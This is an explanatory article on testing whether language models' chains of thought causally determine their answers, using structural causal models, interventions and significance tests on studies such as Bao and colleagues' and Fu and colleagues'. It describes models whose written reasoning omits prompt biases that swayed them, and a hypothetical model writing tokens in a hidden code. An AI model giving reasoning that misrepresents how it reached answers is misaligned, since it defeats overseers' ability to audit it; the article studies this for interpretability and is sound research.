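# Measuring the causal structure of reasoning in language models

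## Chains of thought, training methods and causal models

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Writing it helps models solve many hard problems, and people also read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. That reading assumes a causal link, in which different reasoning would have led to a different answer. Since 2023, researchers have tested this assumption by changing the prompt or the reasoning and observing the effect on the answer.

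### One addition problem

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits problem solving into an instruction (Z), reasoning (X) and an answer (Y). In one example, the instruction is to act as a math teacher and add 625126 and 542611. The reasoning is the digit-by-digit addition, and the answer is the closing sentence with the total, which should be 1,167,737.

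GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, made its first mistake in the hundreds place, where it added 5 and 6 instead of 1 and 6. It then misplaced more digits and ended with a 6 in the millions place. The digits it wrote down form 6,817,137, but it gave the sum as 1,163,737. That answer has only one wrong digit, and it shares only the final 37 with the result of the written steps. It is hard to see how the model could have computed it from those steps.

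Such mismatches were common. On 500 six-digit additions, 64.8% of GPT-3.5's outputs and 74.4% of GPT-4's combined wrong steps with a right answer. GPT-3.5 was correct more often without steps (96.2%) than with them (67.4%). One misread digit is presumably enough to make a chain count as wrong, so these shares are a poor guide to how bad the typical working was. On three-digit multiplication, GPT-3.5 tended to make the opposite error, following correct steps with a wrong product in 44% of cases. In those cases it had often failed to add up its partial results, which suggests that it was using the steps and slipped at the end. A mismatch between steps and answer therefore does not by itself establish what the answer depended on.

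The ambiguity arises because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes each from all the text before it. When GPT-3.5 reached the final sentence, its input included both the original numbers and its own working. It could have added the numbers again, taken the total from its working, or done some of each. The reasoning comes before the answer, but "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one," as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

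Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long passage before their explicit steps, in which they try out approaches and check their work. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) treats this thinking text as a separate variable, T. The explicit steps can then depend on the instruction and T, and the answer can depend on the instruction, T and the explicit steps.

### Faithfulness, correctness and plausibility

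In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Most later work adopts this working definition. Faithfulness is different from correctness. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find the share of the population with at least four. The experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the model's working. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The answer followed the working, even though both were wrong. In the addition problems, the model mostly answered correctly without following its working.

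Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, because the more convincing ones accompany the right answers, even though they have nothing to do with how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation is a simplification and a critic can always find a case where it fails.

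In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put examples into the prompt that favored a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but their written reasoning gave other reasons and never mentioned it. Lanham and colleagues then truncated the reasoning or inserted mistakes into it. In the truncation test, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

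These experiments measure dependence, which is narrower than faithfulness. A model can rely on every step it writes and still leave out a consideration that swayed it, as the biased prompts showed. Lanham and colleagues concede that they cannot check their tests against a separate view of the model's internal process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

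### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, set out the general case for three variables. With the letters used here it reads:

$$Z = f_Z(N_Z), \qquad X = f_X(Z, N_X), \qquad Y = f_Y(Z, X, N_Y)$$

The N terms are independent noise. In a language model, the noise in X and Y is the random sampling of tokens. Each equation also gives part of a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If f_Y does not depend on X, the graph has no arrow from the reasoning to the answer.

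A toy example shows why the equations matter. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question, and in half of the prompts the user hints that the answer is B. Let Z be 1 if the prompt contains the hint, X be 1 if the reasoning argues for B, and Y be 1 if the model answers B. The reasoning matches the hint nine times in ten (X = Z). The answer also matches the hint nine times in ten (Y = Z), by a separate random draw, and the reasoning has no effect on the answer.

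In transcripts from this model, the answer is B in 82% of the cases where the reasoning argues for B (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and in 18% of the cases where it does not, so the reasoning appears to drive the answer. But if an experimenter replaces the model's reasoning with an argument for B every time, the model answers B in 50% of cases (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). It also answers B in 50% of cases when the replacement argues against B.

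The pasting is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation writes as do(X = 1). Formally, it replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves the other equations alone; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as breaking the arrows that point into X. Observing X gives P(Y | X), and setting X gives P(Y | do(X)). The average treatment effect (ATE) is the difference that setting the variable makes to the mean outcome:

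$$\text{ATE} = E[Y \mid do(X=1)] - E[Y \mid do(X=0)]$$

The ATE is zero in the toy model. In a second model, the answer does not depend directly on the hint and agrees with the reasoning 82% of the time, so the ATE is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Transcripts from both models show the same relation between reasoning and answer, so we cannot distinguish the models using data on X and Y alone.

Studies of language models usually compare an altered run with an unaltered one and take accuracy as the outcome, so the ATE becomes E[Y | do(X)] − E[Y]. Bao and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 by replacing the numbers in its reasoning with random digits. On addition, accuracy went from 78.2% with the model's own steps to 76.4% with the altered ones, an ATE of −1.8 percentage points that was not statistically significant. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8%. The model's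 answers therefore depended on the written digits almost entirely for word problems but hardly at all for addition.

Comparing transcripts that share a prompt could in principle replace the intervention, but in practice the model rarely writes the reasoning one would like to compare. The comparison is valid in principle because a language model has no input besides the text, so with a fixed prompt only the random draw varies the reasoning. Bao and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, which removes the random draw, so the same prompt gives essentially the same reasoning every time.

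Wang and colleagues point out that intervening assumes the remaining equations stay the same. Pasting in text does not change a model's weights, but the model may process that text differently from text it wrote. When Bao and colleagues tried swapping names or reordering steps, the models typically ignored the pasted reasoning and started a new line of their own. A small effect can therefore mean either that the model never uses its reasoning or only that it did not use that replacement.

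Three more terms describe a variable's position in the graph, and Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give plain definitions of each:

- A **confounder** causes both of the variables under study. The hint in the first toy model is one: it produces the correlation between reasoning and answer.
- A **mediator** lies on the path from a cause to its effect. In the second toy model the hint affects the answer only through the reasoning, so the reasoning is a mediator.
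- A **collider** is a common effect of two variables. Selecting cases by a collider's value can create a correlation between causes that have nothing to do with each other.

Researchers in this field condition on a collider whenever they keep only the questions that a model answered correctly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this, and describes it as standard practice, meant to separate the quality of reasoning from failure at the task. But a model can get a question right through sound written steps or through a shortcut that it never writes down, so the selection can make the two correlated even if they are independent across all questions. If each is available half the time, independently, and either is enough for a correct answer, then among the correct answers a shortcut was available for all of those with unsound steps but only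 half of those with sound steps.

Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the causal model includes. In a graph with only instruction, reasoning and answer, an arrow from instruction to answer may turn out to run through the thinking text once that text is added as a separate variable. Even the three-variable graph allows several structures, from an ideal chain in which the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning to one in which neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer.

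### Training methods

The structure a model shows may depend on how its developers trained it. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then apply some combination of the methods below to it.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce good responses to instructions. For reasoning models, **distillation** means SFT on text from a stronger model, so the smaller model learns to imitate the reasoning along with the answers. Both methods check only whether the output resembles the examples, not whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

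**Preference training** uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *RLNVR* (2025) summarizes it, developers fine-tune a language model on human demonstrations, train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and then optimize the language model against the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Bao and colleagues use a DPO-trained model to represent RLHF in their experiments, so their findings on "RLHF" partly concern DPO.

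**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which defines the reward for a prompt x and a completion y as

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The checker might compare a number with the known solution, run unit tests on code or verify a formal proof. A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of G attempts at the same question, and each attempt gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

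$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The two successes score about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In the usual form, every token in an attempt gets the same score, whether it is part of the reasoning or the final number.

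RLVR in this form scores only the final answer. Developers often add a small reward for following the output format; *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives it a weight of 0.1, against 0.9 for accuracy. The format reward affects where the reasoning appears in the output, not what it contains. Process reward models, which score intermediate steps, are an alternative, but *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) reports that existing RLVR methods mostly reward only the outcome and so do little to constrain those steps.

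*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the key advantage of RLVR is that there is no flawed reward model to exploit, and that the only failure mode is solutions that pass the check without being correct. The addition problems suggest another failure mode, in which the answer is right but the working is wrong. A checker that looked only at the totals would have given full reward to the 64.8% of GPT-3.5's outputs that had this problem.

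## The ideal causal chain and the structures that depart from it

Bao and colleagues classify each pairing of a model with a task by whether there is an arrow from the reasoning to the answer (X → Y) and whether there is one from the instruction to the answer (Z → Y), which gives four possible structures. The classification leaves out whether the instruction affects the reasoning (Z → X), because they tested only what changes the answer.

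| Type | Arrows into the answer | Is the reasoning faithful? | Do reasoning and answer agree? | Would better reasoning improve the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain (I) | X → Y | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Common cause (II) | Z → Y | Often not | Often not | No |
| Full connection (III) | X → Y and Z → Y | Sometimes not | In between | Perhaps |
| Isolation (IV) | None | No prediction | No prediction | No |

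In the causal chain, the ideal structure, the model draws its answer from the steps. The steps are therefore the reason for the answer, and the two agree unless the model makes a mistake at the end. In the common cause structure, the model forms a latent belief about the answer from the prompt and writes steps to go with it, which Bao and colleagues call explaining rather than reasoning. The steps and answer come separately from that belief and can disagree. Full connection combines these two structures and is what one would expect by default, since a language model computes every token from all the earlier ones. Bao and colleagues accept that every model mixes reasoning and explaining to some extent, so a type only shows which effects were statistically significant. They set isolation aside, and the "no" in its row follows from the missing arrow.

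To test the last column, Bao and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's steps with correct ones. Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 100% on the GSM8K word problems (type I) and from 45.4% to 63.8% on multiplication (type III), but did not improve on addition (type II). The same experiment had helped to decide which tasks had an X → Y arrow, so it is not an independent test of the prediction. The evidence on faithfulness has the same problem, because it consists of the model following misleading hints, which is also how they detected the Z → Y arrow. Only the prediction about agreement has separate support. In a comparison of steps with answers, the type II tasks had the most mismatches.

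The type of causal structure is also a weak indicator of accuracy. GPT-4 averaged 81% across the six tasks and GPT-3.5 averaged 57%, but each showed a causal chain on two of them.

### The thinking text as a fourth variable

For a reasoning model, the ideal chain has one more link: the instruction leads to the thinking text, then to the explicit steps, then to the answer. Fu and colleagues test three arrows into the answer, from Z, T and X. They then reduce the result to the four types by treating T and X as one. If either has a significant effect on the answer, that counts as X → Y, while Z → Y keeps its meaning. Three arrows allow eight combinations, of which Fu and colleagues distinguish seven as minor types:

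| Major type | What affects the answer directly |
|---|---|
| Causal chain (I) | X alone; or X and T |
| Common cause (II) | Z alone |
| Full connection (III) | Z and X; or Z and T; or all three |
| Isolation (IV) | None of them |

The combination missing from the classification appears to be the one in which only the thinking text (T) affects the answer. Under the merging rule, it would count as a causal chain, even though the explicit steps would not affect the answer. The explicit steps also have no effect when the answer depends on Z and T, which counts as full connection. For someone who reads only the explicit steps, such a model is no better than one with a common cause.

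The thinking text can still be useful when the T → Y arrow is missing, because the test for this arrow holds the explicit steps fixed and so can only detect influence that bypasses them. DeepSeek-R1 had no T → Y arrow on any of six tasks, but its thinking may well have shaped the steps it then wrote. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained mainly with RLVR, had the arrow on four of six. Fu and colleagues regard both patterns as compatible with the ideal.

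### The ideal as two conditions

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, express a similar ideal through conditional independence. In the letters used here, with ⊥ for "is independent of", it reads:

$$Y \not\perp X \mid Z \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y \perp Z \mid X$$

The first condition is that the answer depends on the reasoning when the instruction is held fixed. The second is that the answer does not depend on the instruction when the reasoning is held fixed.

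The first toy model from the previous section has a common cause structure. Its answer matches the user's hint 90% of the time and does not depend on the reasoning. When the hint is present, the model answers B in 90% of cases whichever answer the reasoning supports, so the first condition fails. When the reasoning supports B, the model answers B in 90% of cases with the hint and 10% without it, so the second condition fails too. The other toy model is a causal chain. Its answer agrees with the reasoning 82% of the time regardless of the hint, so it meets both conditions.

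A third model might answer B in 95% of cases when the hint and the reasoning both favor B, 50% when only one does, and 5% when neither does. Both the reasoning and the hint affect its answer, so it meets the first condition but fails the second. This structure is called full connection. In isolation, nothing in the graph affects the answer, so the model fails the first condition and trivially meets the second.

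These conditions must describe what happens when an experimenter sets the variables. At temperature zero, the reasoning hardly varies for a given prompt, so every model would seem to break the first condition if we looked only at transcripts.

Yu and colleagues differ from Bao and colleagues in two ways. Their second condition concerns the whole question, not just the wording around it, and they test it by asking a second model to read the reasoning. This test measures whether the text is complete and clear, not whether the first model went back to the question. The first toy model could pass it by writing a clear, complete argument for B while taking its answer from the hint. Yu and colleagues describe this failure, in which the reasoning is easy to check but has no causal link to the answer, and the opposite one, in which the answer depends heavily on steps that are vague or incomplete.

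### Whether people reason in a chain

Bao and colleagues present the ideal as a description of how people reason. They write that studies suggest rational humans follow a causal chain from instruction to steps to conclusion on complex problems. They cite three works of psychology, but these are mainly about how people reason about causes in the world, which is a different subject.

In one set of experiments on deductive arguments about cause and effect, people's judgments depended more on whether other causes or blocking conditions were available than on the logical form of the argument. So people were using what they knew about the subject as well as what the argument stated. This is hardly evidence for a causal chain, though it is compatible with one if that knowledge entered through their reasoning.

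*Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004) supports the idea that people solve some problems in dependent steps. When people look at a diagram of a pulley system and work out which way a pulley turns, they take longer for pulleys further from the pulled end of the rope. They look at the pulley in question and the parts before it in the sequence, but not at later parts. They seem to work through the machine piece by piece, with each inference building on the last.

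It does not support the idea that those steps are the ones people would write down. Remembering a visual pattern interfered with the task more than remembering words did, and people gestured the motions before they described them. In another experiment that Hegarty reviews, people judged the angle at which water would pour out of a wide glass and a narrow one. They did very poorly when they answered from explicit knowledge but were almost always right when they closed their eyes and tilted a real or imagined glass. The two sets of answers were not systematically related. Simulation is also only one of several strategies. People who solved gear problems by imagining the rotation discovered that neighboring gears turn in opposite directions, and from then on they used that rule.

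The third work, *Causality in Thought* (Sloman and Lagnado, 2015), endorses causal networks as the best standard for how people should reason about causes, but finds them incomplete as an account of how people think. None of this shows that a person's conclusion depends only on the steps they would report.

A better argument for the ideal chain doesn't depend on human psychology, though. Yu and colleagues point out that an outside reader can check how a model solved a problem only if the written reasoning both affects the answer and contains what matters. Auditors need this whether or not people's own reasoning meets the same standard. The chain also has a practical benefit, because when the answer follows the steps, correcting the steps corrects the answer.

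The main argument against the chain is that it makes the answer only as good as the reasoning text. In the television example from the previous section, the model carried the altered 20% through to a wrong answer, as the chain requires. A model that used the 24% from the question instead would have been more useful, but it would have departed from the ideal chain.

### What counts as the instruction

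Here, "instruction" means everything in the prompt except the question, although in ordinary speech it would include the question. The researchers vary only the instruction and keep the question, the task and the model the same. Bao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the task description, so that a request to act as a math teacher became, for example, one to treat the problem as a recipe in a busy kitchen or to rule on it as a judge. They also added remarks such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. Fu and colleagues used only the misleading remark.

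This makes the second condition easy to accept, because a sum should not depend on whether the prompt mentions a chef, especially after the model has written out the steps. But it also leaves out the most obvious way to bypass the reasoning, which is to work out the answer directly from the question. The graph has no variable for the question, so this bypass can only show up indirectly. If a model adds the two numbers again without using its steps or the hint, neither arrow appears and the result is isolation.

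Fu and colleagues interpret isolation as memorization. They argue that if neither the wording nor the steps affect the answer, the question alone determines it, so the model must be recalling a stored answer. Bao and colleagues allow that the answer might instead be random. Isolation can also appear because the model computes the answer internally without writing anything down, or because the experiment fails to find an effect for reasons unrelated to the model's method. In both papers, Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, shows the isolation type on three-digit multiplication. It got one problem in 500 right, so corrupting its steps could hardly lower its accuracy, and it had plainly not memorized the answers.

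Bao and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer without any reasoning, which allows a further check. ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA are sets of logic problems.

| Task | GPT-4 without reasoning | GPT-4 with reasoning | Type in Bao and colleagues | Type in Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit addition | 99.6% | 99.8% | II | II |
| Three-digit multiplication | 48.8% | 81.6% | I | I |
| GSM8K | 49.6% | 94.6% | I | IV |
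| ProofWriter | 55.2% | 70.8% | III | I |
| FOLIO | 70.1% | 68.6% | IV | IV |
| LogiQA | 70.2% | 68.8% | IV | IV |

In the earlier classification, the three tasks with an X → Y arrow (types I and III) are exactly the three on which reasoning made GPT-4 more accurate. One would hope for this match from a sensible test, but six tasks is a small sample. GPT-3.5 fits the pattern less well, because its reasoning affected its answers on multiplication and LogiQA but made them less accurate.

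The later classification moves GSM8K from a causal chain to isolation because the test changed. Correct steps raised GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K by a significant 5.2 percentage points, while random digits in its steps lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, which was not significant. Fu and colleagues count only the harmful changes, so the classification no longer includes an arrow from the steps to the answer. But "memorizing" is the wrong word for this, because GPT-4 solved about half of these problems without reasoning and nearly all of them with it. For at least the other half, it cannot have had a stored answer that it could simply recall.

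### Hard cases

**Knowing the answer already.** A model asked for 2 + 2 will presumably answer 4 even if someone pastes in steps that lead to 5. Neither arrow appears, so this is isolation, and "memorizing" is probably an accurate description here. It is much less clear that anything is wrong, since neither the model nor a reader checking the answer needs the reasoning.

One can defend the ideal by restricting it to problems that require reasoning, but then many of the type II and type IV results are not failures of reasoning. Bao and colleagues speak of complex problems, and Fu and colleagues say that all their datasets require a chain of thought. But they include addition, which GPT-3.5 did better without steps, and GPT-4 gained nothing from reasoning on FOLIO or LogiQA. A model that writes out steps it does not need still misleads anyone who takes those steps as its method. That is a problem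 with the text, though, and the model's way of getting the answer may be good.

**Repairing a corrupted step.** Repair is a likely explanation for GPT-4's result on GSM8K. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered a number in correct solutions to math word problems and let the model continue from there. Sometimes the model pointed out the mistake, fixed it and reached the right answer, which they call faithful recovery. Sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning any mistake, which they call unfaithful recovery.

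A test based on accuracy cannot distinguish silent recovery from announced repair. In both cases the answer survives the corruption, which is taken as evidence against an X → Y arrow. That inference is fair for a silent recovery, where the model got its answer from somewhere other than the text, but mistaken for an announced repair, where the answer may depend entirely on the corrected steps the model has just written. One also cannot assume a fixed ratio between the two. When Yee and colleagues increased the size of the error from 1 to 101, GPT-4 made more announced repairs and fewer silent recoveries, while Claude 3 Opus mainly made more silent recoveries.

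The best reply is to define X as everything the model writes before its answer, including repairs. An announced repair then fits the causal chain, but the experimenter no longer controls X. Making the model answer straight after the corrupted text would restore control, but it would also prevent the model from repairing errors, which is a useful behavior. Bao and colleagues instead looked for corruptions that would keep the model following the reasoning it was given. In the logic problems, negating statements at the beginning or in the middle made no significant difference, so they negated the last third. This reduces the problem of repairs, but choosing a corruption because it has an effect also makes the test more likely to find a causal arrow.

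**Checking against the question.** Models seem able to check their reasoning against the question, as careful people do. GPT-4 recovered from errors most often when Yee and colleagues altered a number already stated in the question or earlier working, where it could look the number up. It recovered least often when they altered a calculated value and repeated the wrong value further on. Looking back at the question violates the strict form of the second condition, in which the question should add nothing to the reasoning. It doesn't violate Bao and colleagues' definition, because the question stays fixed, but each successful check still weakens the measured X → Y effect, so a model that checked its work perfectly could be classified as the isolation type.

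The defender can fairly reply that the model should write the check down. If the model writes that the figure in the question is 24%, not 20%, a reader can see where the correction came from, and the answer can again depend on the text alone. A silent check may improve the answer, but readers can't inspect it. The written reasoning is then incomplete, and a standard meant for outside readers should score it lower.

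**Text with a hidden meaning.** The hardest case for the chain is text that meets both conditions but may not mean what it appears to mean. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person would write whatever helps them continue, perhaps in a private code, and an observer could easily misread it. A model's written tokens likewise carry the computation from one step to the next, but their role in that computation need not match their English meaning.

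Their example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number is computed from all the earlier ones. A hypothetical program adds 10 to each number in its working, so it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. To continue, it subtracts 10 from each entry, computes the next number and adds 10 again. At the end it subtracts 10 and reports 42. If an experimenter changes the 24 to 25, the answer changes to 44. This is a perfect causal chain because the answer depends on the written numbers and no hint or rewording affects it, but a reader who takes those numbers literally is wrong about every one of them.

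The unshifted version is not a full explanation either. Computing 42 requires the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, but they do not include the rule that produces it, and a different program could write the same numbers. Levy and colleagues conclude that a text can drive correct reasoning without being a faithful explanation of it. Predicting that a causal chain will mostly be faithful therefore also requires assuming that the model uses the text in its ordinary sense.

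The second reader that Yu and colleagues use offers some protection. A reader who did not spot the shift would not get 42 from 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and would fall back on the question if it was available. But this only works when the plain reading is obscure or leads to a different answer. If the text also contains an ordinary argument for the same answer, the reader will follow that argument and miss the code. The Catalan program shows that such a code is possible, but it doesn't show that language models commonly use one. Without evidence of a code, the ordinary reading is a reasonable default, but the arrows don't confirm it.

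## Testing for each causal arrow by intervention

An experimenter can tell which of the four types a model shows on a task by setting variables from outside and seeing which ones change its answer. Bao and colleagues developed this test in the first version of *LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners* (2024), and Fu and colleagues extended it to reasoning models. The test needs no access to a model's internals, because the experimenter only has to paste text into the prompt.

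### The procedure

The model first solves every problem in a set, and the experimenter saves its reasoning. The model then answers each problem again, given the instruction, the question and the saved reasoning. Its accuracy in this run is the baseline. Next, the experimenter changes one variable, holds the others fixed, and reruns the same problems.

| Variable | What the experimenter does | Used by |
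|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Puts random digits into math steps, or negates the last third of the statements in a logic problem | Both papers |
| Reasoning | Substitutes the gold-standard steps that come with the dataset | Bao and colleagues |
| Instruction | Rewords it for another role, such as a detective or a chef | Bao and colleagues |
| Instruction | Adds "I think the correct answer is" and a wrong answer | Both papers |
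| Thinking text | Puts random content into parts of it | Fu and colleagues |

For arithmetic tasks, Bao and colleagues created the wrong answer in the hint by changing one digit of the correct answer. For multiple-choice tasks, they used one of the incorrect options. They tested each change to the instruction twice, first with the model's own steps in the prompt and then with the gold-standard steps. The second test was not possible on FOLIO and LogiQA, which don't include gold-standard steps.

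Each arrow has its own average treatment effect. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effects are

$$\text{ATE}_{X \to Y} = E[Y \mid Z, do(X)] - E[Y \mid Z]$$

$$\text{ATE}_{Z \to Y} = E[Y \mid X, do(Z)] - E[Y \mid X]$$

For a reasoning model, both formulas also hold the thinking text T fixed, and a third changes T while holding Z and X fixed.

These effects are hard to compare between models that start from different accuracies. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an intervention takes one model from 0.9 to 0 and another from 0.7 to 0. Both models lose everything they had, but their ATEs differ. Fu and colleagues therefore divide the effect by the largest one possible, which gives the relative average treatment effect:

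$$\text{R-ATE} = \frac{\text{ATE}}{\text{largest possible ATE}} = \frac{A_{\text{baseline}} - A_{\text{changed}}}{A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The A terms are accuracies. The second form applies because all of their interventions are meant to lower accuracy, which can't fall below zero. If accuracy rises instead, they record an effect of zero.

Both papers use McNemar's test to decide whether an effect is significant. The test ignores every problem that the model got right both times or wrong both times. Let b be the number of problems lost (right before the change, wrong after it) and c the number gained. If the change made no difference to accuracy, each of these b + c problems would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. For unequal b and c, the exact version of the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

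$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Bao and colleagues add an arrow to the graph if any test of it gives p < 0.01. On tasks with gold-standard steps, they therefore have two chances to find X → Y and four to find Z → Y. The arrows in the graph determine its type: X → Y alone is type I, Z → Y alone is type II, both are type III, and neither is type IV.

### Two worked cases

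Each of the two cases below uses 500 problems.

| Model and task | Change | Accuracy | R-ATE | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, addition | Random digits in the reasoning | 0.782 → 0.764 | 2.3% | No |
| GPT-3.5, addition | Wrong hint | 0.782 → 0.228 | 70.8% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | Random explicit steps | 0.990 → 0.652 | 34.1% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | Random thinking text | 0.990 → 0.988 | 0.2% | No |
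| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | Wrong hint | 0.990 → 0.982 | 0.8% | No |

GPT-3.5 answered 391 additions correctly when the prompt contained its own reasoning steps, 382 when the digits in those steps were random, and only 114 when the instruction included a wrong total suggested by the user. The answer depends on the instruction but not on the reasoning, so the instruction is a common cause of both.

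The result for random digits is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 2.6% of GPT-3.5's chains on this task were correct in the first place, which left little to corrupt. The result for gold-standard steps is more informative, because these steps replaced mostly wrong working with correct working and still did not help (76.8%). Rewording the instruction, without adding a hint, lowered accuracy by a significant 12.6 points.

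DeepSeek-R1 computed 495 products correctly, but only 326 when its explicit steps were random. Changing the thinking text reduced the number of correct answers by a net one, and the hint reduced it by four. Only the explicit steps have a significant effect, so the model's causal structure here is a chain.

That effect was only partial, which the label doesn't show. R1 still got 65% of the products right with corrupted steps, which would hardly be possible if it took its answers from those steps alone. GPT-4, which is also type I on multiplication, got only 4% right with corrupted steps. R1 may have repaired the steps, multiplied the numbers again, or used its thinking text, which the experimenters had left intact.

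Fu and colleagues change one variable at a time, so they cannot detect a backup, meaning a variable that affects the answer only when another fails. Suppose R1 takes the answer from the explicit steps when they make sense and from the thinking text when they do not. Corrupting the thinking text alone would then change nothing, and the graph would have no T → Y arrow, even though R1 recovers hundreds of answers from the thinking text when the explicit steps fail. Corrupting both at once would show whether the thinking text is a backup.

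### Results for four models from 2023

Bao and colleagues ran their tests on four models and six tasks, which makes 24 pairs. Full connection was the most common type.

| Model | I | II | III | IV | Tasks with an X → Y arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **4** | **5** | **10** | **5** | **14** |

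In the first version of the paper, Bao and colleagues described a "ladder" that models tend to climb toward the causal chain as they get larger. In the published 2025 version, they express surprise that a larger model alone does not strengthen the structure. The later reading fits the table better. From the smaller to the larger Llama model, the only pair with a known difference in size, the number of tasks with an X → Y arrow doubled, but neither model had a causal chain on any task. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the number fell from five to three.

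Bao and colleagues also checked how often the reasoning was right and the answer wrong, or the reverse. For arithmetic, they had GPT-3.5 convert the written steps into equations and compared these with the standard ones. For the other tasks, two authors read 200 solutions per task and agreed on 96% of the 100 they both read. They did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only.

| Type | Pairs | Reasoning and answer disagree |
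|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 0% to 18% |
| II | 2 | 65% to 74% |
| III | 4 | 6% to 44% |
| IV | 2 | 1% to 7% |

The difference between types I and II is in the predicted direction, but both type II pairs are addition, so the difference could be specific to that task. The 18% for type I comes from GPT-4 on multiplication, where nearly all the mismatches were correct steps followed by a wrong product. In one of them, GPT-4 had to add 3,432, 17,160 and 514,800 and wrote 533,392 instead of 535,392. As with GPT-3.5's products, the model seems to have used its steps and slipped at the end.

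Type IV has some of the lowest rates, although by definition neither tested variable affected the answer. Both Type IV pairs are GPT-4 on logic problems. A model that can pick the right option without its reasoning can presumably also write an argument that ends at that option. Agreement between reasoning and answer is therefore poor evidence that one caused the other.

### How many answers decide an arrow

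A wrong hint lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on addition by 1.8 points, from 0.996 to 0.978. Random digits lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by the same amount, but only R1's drop was significant. That drop is the only reason R1 is classified as full connection on addition rather than as a causal chain.

A model that loses nine problems and gains none has the same net loss as one that loses ten and gains one, but the two splits can lead to different results. The exact test gives p = 2/512, or about 0.004, for the first split, which is low enough to count as an arrow. For the second it gives p = 24/2048, or about 0.012, which is too high. A common approximation based on the chi-squared distribution would give about 0.007 for the second split and so produce an arrow, which means the choice between the exact test and the approximation can also decide the result.

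Starting accuracy also affects the result. R1 had only two wrong answers at baseline, compared with 109 for GPT-3.5, so at most two could turn right by chance and offset R1's losses. The same small loss is therefore more likely to count as an arrow for a model that is nearly always right.

| Model, task and change | Problems | Net loss | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, addition, random digits | 500 | 9 (1.8 points) | No |
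| DeepSeek-R1, addition, hint | 500 | 9 (1.8 points) | Yes |
| GPT-3.5, ProofWriter, hint | 600 | 10 (1.7 points) | Yes |
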